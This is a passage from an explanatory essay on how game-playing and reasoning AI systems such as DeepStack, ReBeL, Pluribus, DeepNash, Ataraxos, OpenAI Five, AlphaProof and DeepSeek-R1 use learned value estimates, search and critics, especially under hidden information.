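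KataGo's self-play had rarely produced such positions, so its values for them were only weakly related to real results. Opponents can therefore exploit a learned value function much as they can Sterelny's simple detection systems, even in a program that beats every human in ordinary games.

### Why hidden information changes the value of a position

In chess, both players see the whole position, so its value under perfect play does not depend on how they reached it. This is not true when players hide something from each other. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a version of rock, paper, scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 then chooses without seeing that choice. The best strategy for both is to play rock 40 percent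 of the time, paper 40 percent and scissors 20 percent.

Against that strategy, every choice has an expected result of zero. Rock, for example, loses one point to paper 40 percent of the time and wins two points against scissors 20 percent of the time. A program looking one move ahead would therefore value all three resulting positions at 0, which gives it no basis for playing rock twice as often as scissors. These values would even allow it to always play rock, but an opponent who knew this would always play paper and win a point every game. The position after player 1 chooses rock is worth 0 or −1 depending on how often player 1 chooses rock, so a plain V(s) is not well defined.

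The solution is to make beliefs part of the state. Suppose player 2 knows how often player 1 makes each choice and gives the best reply.

| Player 1's rock, paper, scissors | Player 2's best reply | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | Paper | −1 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | Paper | −0.3 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | Rock | −0.33 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | All equally good | 0 |

Each set of beliefs has one value, and the value is highest at the best strategy, so a search over beliefs can find it.

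In poker, players form beliefs from each other's bets. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses Kuhn poker, a three-card version of the game. Suppose the first player always bets with the king, bets a third of the time with the jack and never bets with the queen. If this player checks (declines to bet), Bayes' rule gives a 60 percent chance of the queen, 40 percent of the jack and none of the king. If the player's strategy were instead to check with every card, all three would remain equally likely. The second player's prospects differ between the two cases, even though the public history is the same.

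The network therefore needs both the public history and a probability distribution over each player's possible cards. Researchers call this combination a public belief state. A network that receives only the public history cannot give the right value, and adding the actual hidden card doesn't help, because the opponent cannot respond to a card they have not seen.

Brown and colleagues explain why this works by imagining a game with a referee. Each player has one of 52 cards, which only the referee can see. On each turn, a player announces the probability of folding, calling or raising with every possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the real card. Neither player knows anything the other doesn't, yet the game is strategically identical to the original. But each turn now consists of 156 probabilities, so a program cannot try every option as it would in chess.

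### A value for every hand

DeepStack avoids searching through all those combinations by using a network to estimate a separate expected value for each hand that either player might hold. The network takes as input the public cards, the size of the pot and the probabilities of both players' hands (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017).

The rock, paper, scissors game shows how a search can use such a list. If player 1 always plays rock, player 2 replies with paper. Against paper, rock is worth −1, paper 0 and scissors +2, so the search moves player 1 towards scissors. Player 2's best reply then changes, and so do the values. DeepStack repeats this adjustment many times and averages the strategies. The average is close to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. DeepStack has to run the network again after each adjustment because the beliefs at the ends of the lines have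 changed.

DeepStack plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Looking at most four actions ahead reduces this to about 10¹⁷. Also limiting the bet sizes to a few reduces it to about 10⁷, which DeepStack can handle in under five seconds. The program stores no policy and computes its strategy afresh at every decision, so without its value network it would have to search to the end of the hand each time.

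Moravčík and colleagues proved that, if the search considers every action, the amount a perfect opponent could win from DeepStack is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where ε is the largest error in the values, T is the number of rounds of adjustment, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. More computing shrinks only the second term. Over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, DeepStack won an average of 0.49 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Professionals consider 0.05 a sizable margin.

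DeepStack's network learned from millions of randomly generated poker situations, while ReBeL, built by Brown and colleagues, learned from situations that its own search reached in self-play. When they instead trained ReBeL's value network on random beliefs in a simplified poker game, the network learned nothing useful. DeepStack had used expert knowledge about which situations matter to avoid this problem. ReBeL needed much less of that knowledge, and it beat Dong Kim, a top professional, by 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 0.069.

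Pluribus beat elite players at poker with more than two players and had no value network. Its developers computed several complete strategies in advance. At the end of each line of search, Pluribus lets every player choose one of these strategies for the rest of the hand and calculates the expected result. Its search therefore uses expected values, but the program calculates them during the search, much as early Go programs did with playouts. This is easier in poker than in Go because a hand ends after at most four rounds of betting. The method needs good starting strategies and requires more computation as their number grows.

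### Stratego with and without search

DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, had a value output during training but chose its moves from its policy alone. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A poker player can hold 1,326 hands, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, so no network could list a value for each. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), who built DeepNash, concluded in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that search was intractable. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon.

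A critic avoids much of the difficulty that hidden information causes for search. It estimates results under the players' current strategies, which determine what each player should believe about the hidden information. If training changes those strategies, the critic can learn the new values from new games, whereas a search has to evaluate a change of strategy before anyone has played it.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that does search. It has a second network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples many possible arrangements of those pieces, simulates play after candidate moves using its own policy for both sides, and averages the value output over the positions it reaches. It then makes one limited adjustment to the policy's probabilities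 and samples a move from the result.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 2095 |
| Full search, about 1.26 seconds per move | 2218 |
| Search that guesses pieces as if the opponent moved at random | 2148 |
| Search with no pull towards the trained policy | 1733 |

With full search, Ataraxos should score about 67 percent against its policy alone. Without the pull towards the policy, it should score only about 11 percent. Sokota and colleagues explain that this search exploits quirks in the program's own play that other opponents do not share. The values estimate the result when both sides follow the trained policy, so they become less reliable as the search moves away from it.

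Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. DeepNash had lost to him at a demonstration in 2023. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. Most of its strength did not depend on search during play. In Barrage, a version with eight pieces per side, the policy alone won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. It beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21. With search added, it beat him by 31 wins to 14, although he had already had 50 games to study its style.

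Ataraxos also uses its values to select moves for training, keeping only those whose estimated advantage is far from zero in either direction. This made each training round about 2.5 times as fast and improved the final policy. A similar filter halved the computation in each training round for the agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026). Generals.io is a real-time game with hidden information, and the agent beat the game's two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

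In Stratego, Ataraxos learned to move its pieces from advantages that relied partly on later value estimates, but it learned to arrange them better from the final results of games than from bootstrapped estimates. Sokota and colleagues call this unusual, though developers of language models have found the same when training on reasoning problems.

### Real-time games

OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map that each side sees only in part. In 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 public games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that each hero has between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions at a typical step. A game lasts about 20,000 steps, and the program reacts to events in 217 milliseconds on average. OpenAI Five learned by PPO and chose actions from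 its policy, without search.

Training relied heavily on the critic. Berner and colleagues used λ = 0.95, so the credit an action received for effects more than about 13 seconds (100 steps) later depended almost entirely on the critic. The agent still kept improving when training gave weight to rewards 6 to 12 minutes away. Frequent rewards, such as those for collecting resources, made the critic's task easier.

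A critic also let the program learn from unfinished games. At first, the developers waited for each game to end before training on it. By then the data could be hours old, and the policy had changed so much that the updates were often useless or harmful. They switched to sending segments of about 34 seconds for training and relied on the critic to estimate the expected reward from the rest of the game.

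OpenAI Five used a value with search in one part of the game, the draft, where the teams take turns choosing heroes before play begins. The developers had added an output predicting the chance of winning to see how the program assessed a game, and later realised that it could also rate line-ups (OpenAI, 2018). In a week, they computed a prediction for each of 11 million possible match-ups and wrote a tree search to pick heroes. In one exhibition game, the audience chose a deliberately bad team for the program. The program predicted a 2.9 percent chance of winning before the game started, and it lost.

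The same agent therefore used its policy when it had to choose among thousands of actions in a fraction of a second, and searched over values when it had to choose among 18 heroes in slow turns. Its predictions reflected how well it could play the heroes, not how strong they were in general. For instance, it rated Earthshaker low because it had never learned to use one of his skills well.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, also used actor-critic training and no tree search in play. Świechowski and colleagues put the number of options per turn in the original StarCraft at 10⁵⁰ or more. Berner and colleagues note that AlphaStar's critic took the whole game as input, including what was hidden from the policy, and that this improved training. The critic could use hidden information because the finished program doesn't run it, as with the critics given reference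 solutions to maths problems.

### Proofs, language models and robots

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, applies AlphaZero's approach to mathematics. Its network suggests next steps in a proof and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a tree search uses both. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so a wrong value estimate can waste computing time but cannot make a false proof pass. Lean also computes exactly what remains to be proved after each step, just as the rules of chess determine the position after each move.

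The developers of DeepSeek-R1 tried a similar approach on ordinary written reasoning and reported in 2025 that it did not scale. They had the model divide its answers into parts and used a trained value model to guide a tree search through them. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so they limited how much the search could expand each part, and the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide every step. Search with a value model could still improve answers when the model was in use, but AlphaZero's cycle of repeatedly learning from its own searches failed. They trained R1 with GRPO instead, so the finished system uses no learned value at any stage.

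Search may have worked in AlphaProof and not in R1 because Lean tracks exactly what remains to be proved, while written reasoning has no such record. This is only a plausible guess, since the two projects also differed in their models, budgets and methods.

In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence used a value network to train π*0.6, a model that controls robots to fold laundry and make espresso. The network estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task, and the developers use it to label recorded actions as better or worse than expected. The policy learns to produce either kind of action depending on the label it is given, and in use the label is always set to "better". A decision transformer is similarly given a desired result, but the label in π*0.6 specifies an action that beats an expected value. The robot does not need the value network while it works.

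### The systems side by side

| System | Simulator | Branching | Horizon | Hidden information | Time per decision | Use of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 (chess) | Exact rules | About 35 | About 80 moves | None | Adjustable; 1.5 seconds in one test | Search in play |
| KataGo (Go) | Exact rules | About 180 | About 150 moves | None | Adjustable | Search in training and play |
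| DeepStack (poker) | Exact rules | A few bet sizes | Four betting rounds | 1,326 hands | Under 5 seconds | Search in play; some training targets |
| ReBeL (poker) | Exact rules | Up to 9 actions | Four betting rounds | 1,326 hands | Under 5 seconds | Search in training and play |
| Pluribus (poker) | Exact rules | A few bet sizes | Four betting rounds | 1,326 hands per player | Seconds | Search in play, with no value network |
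| DeepNash (Stratego) | Exact rules, for training | Tens of moves | Hundreds of moves | Over 10³³ arrangements | One network run | Critic in training |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Exact rules and guessed pieces | Tens of moves | Hundreds of moves | Over 10³³ arrangements | About 1.3 seconds | Critic in training; search in play |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | Game engine, for training | 8,000 to 80,000 | About 20,000 steps | Unseen parts of the map | About 0.2 seconds | Critic in training; search when picking heroes |
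| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | Game engine, for training | Perhaps 10⁵⁰ | Thousands of actions | Unseen parts of the map | Real time | Critic in training |
| AlphaProof (mathematics) | Proof checker | Open-ended | Length of the proof | None | Up to days per problem | Search in training and play |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | None for single steps | Over 100,000 tokens | Thousands of tokens | None | One network run per token | None |

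All of these systems except DeepSeek-R1 use estimates of expected value somewhere. None of them normally chooses actions by directly comparing a network's values, the way TD-Gammon's first version did. The programs that use values during play do so only through search. They can simulate the results of their actions and have a second or more to choose each one. The programs that must act within a fraction of a second use values only for training.

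### Limits of the engineering record

The features in the table tend to occur together. Dota and StarCraft combine hidden information, huge numbers of actions, long games and little time to think, so these cases do not show which feature prevented search during play. Stratego is the one game where two strong programs differ in whether they use search. Ataraxos showed that search with values can work despite hidden information on Stratego's scale, which DeepNash might have suggested was impossible in 2022. Developers had merely lacked a good method, and the same may be true for other games in the table whose programs play without search.

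Developers also choose methods for reasons unrelated to the task. The OpenAI Five team considered Q-learning and evolution strategies early on and kept PPO because it was the first method to make progress. Berner and colleagues say they settled many details, even large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, because full comparisons would have cost too much. Similarly, developers of language models dropped the critic partly because of the memory it needs, and they might have kept it with a different generation of hardware.

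Researchers seldom publish their failed projects, though DeepSeek did describe its failed search. A project can also fail because of a program's details rather than its basic design. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) rebuilt DeepStack and found that their copy lost to Slumbot, a strong poker program. They then improved the value networks and the search, and the resulting program, Supremus, beat Slumbot by a very large margin. A team that stopped at the first version could have concluded that value networks do not suit poker.

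The successes are also not independent. KataGo, Leela Chess Zero and AlphaProof all took their combination of policy, value and search from AlphaZero, and ReBeL built on both AlphaZero and DeepStack. Counting each system as separate evidence for value functions would exaggerate how often developers arrived at the idea on their own.
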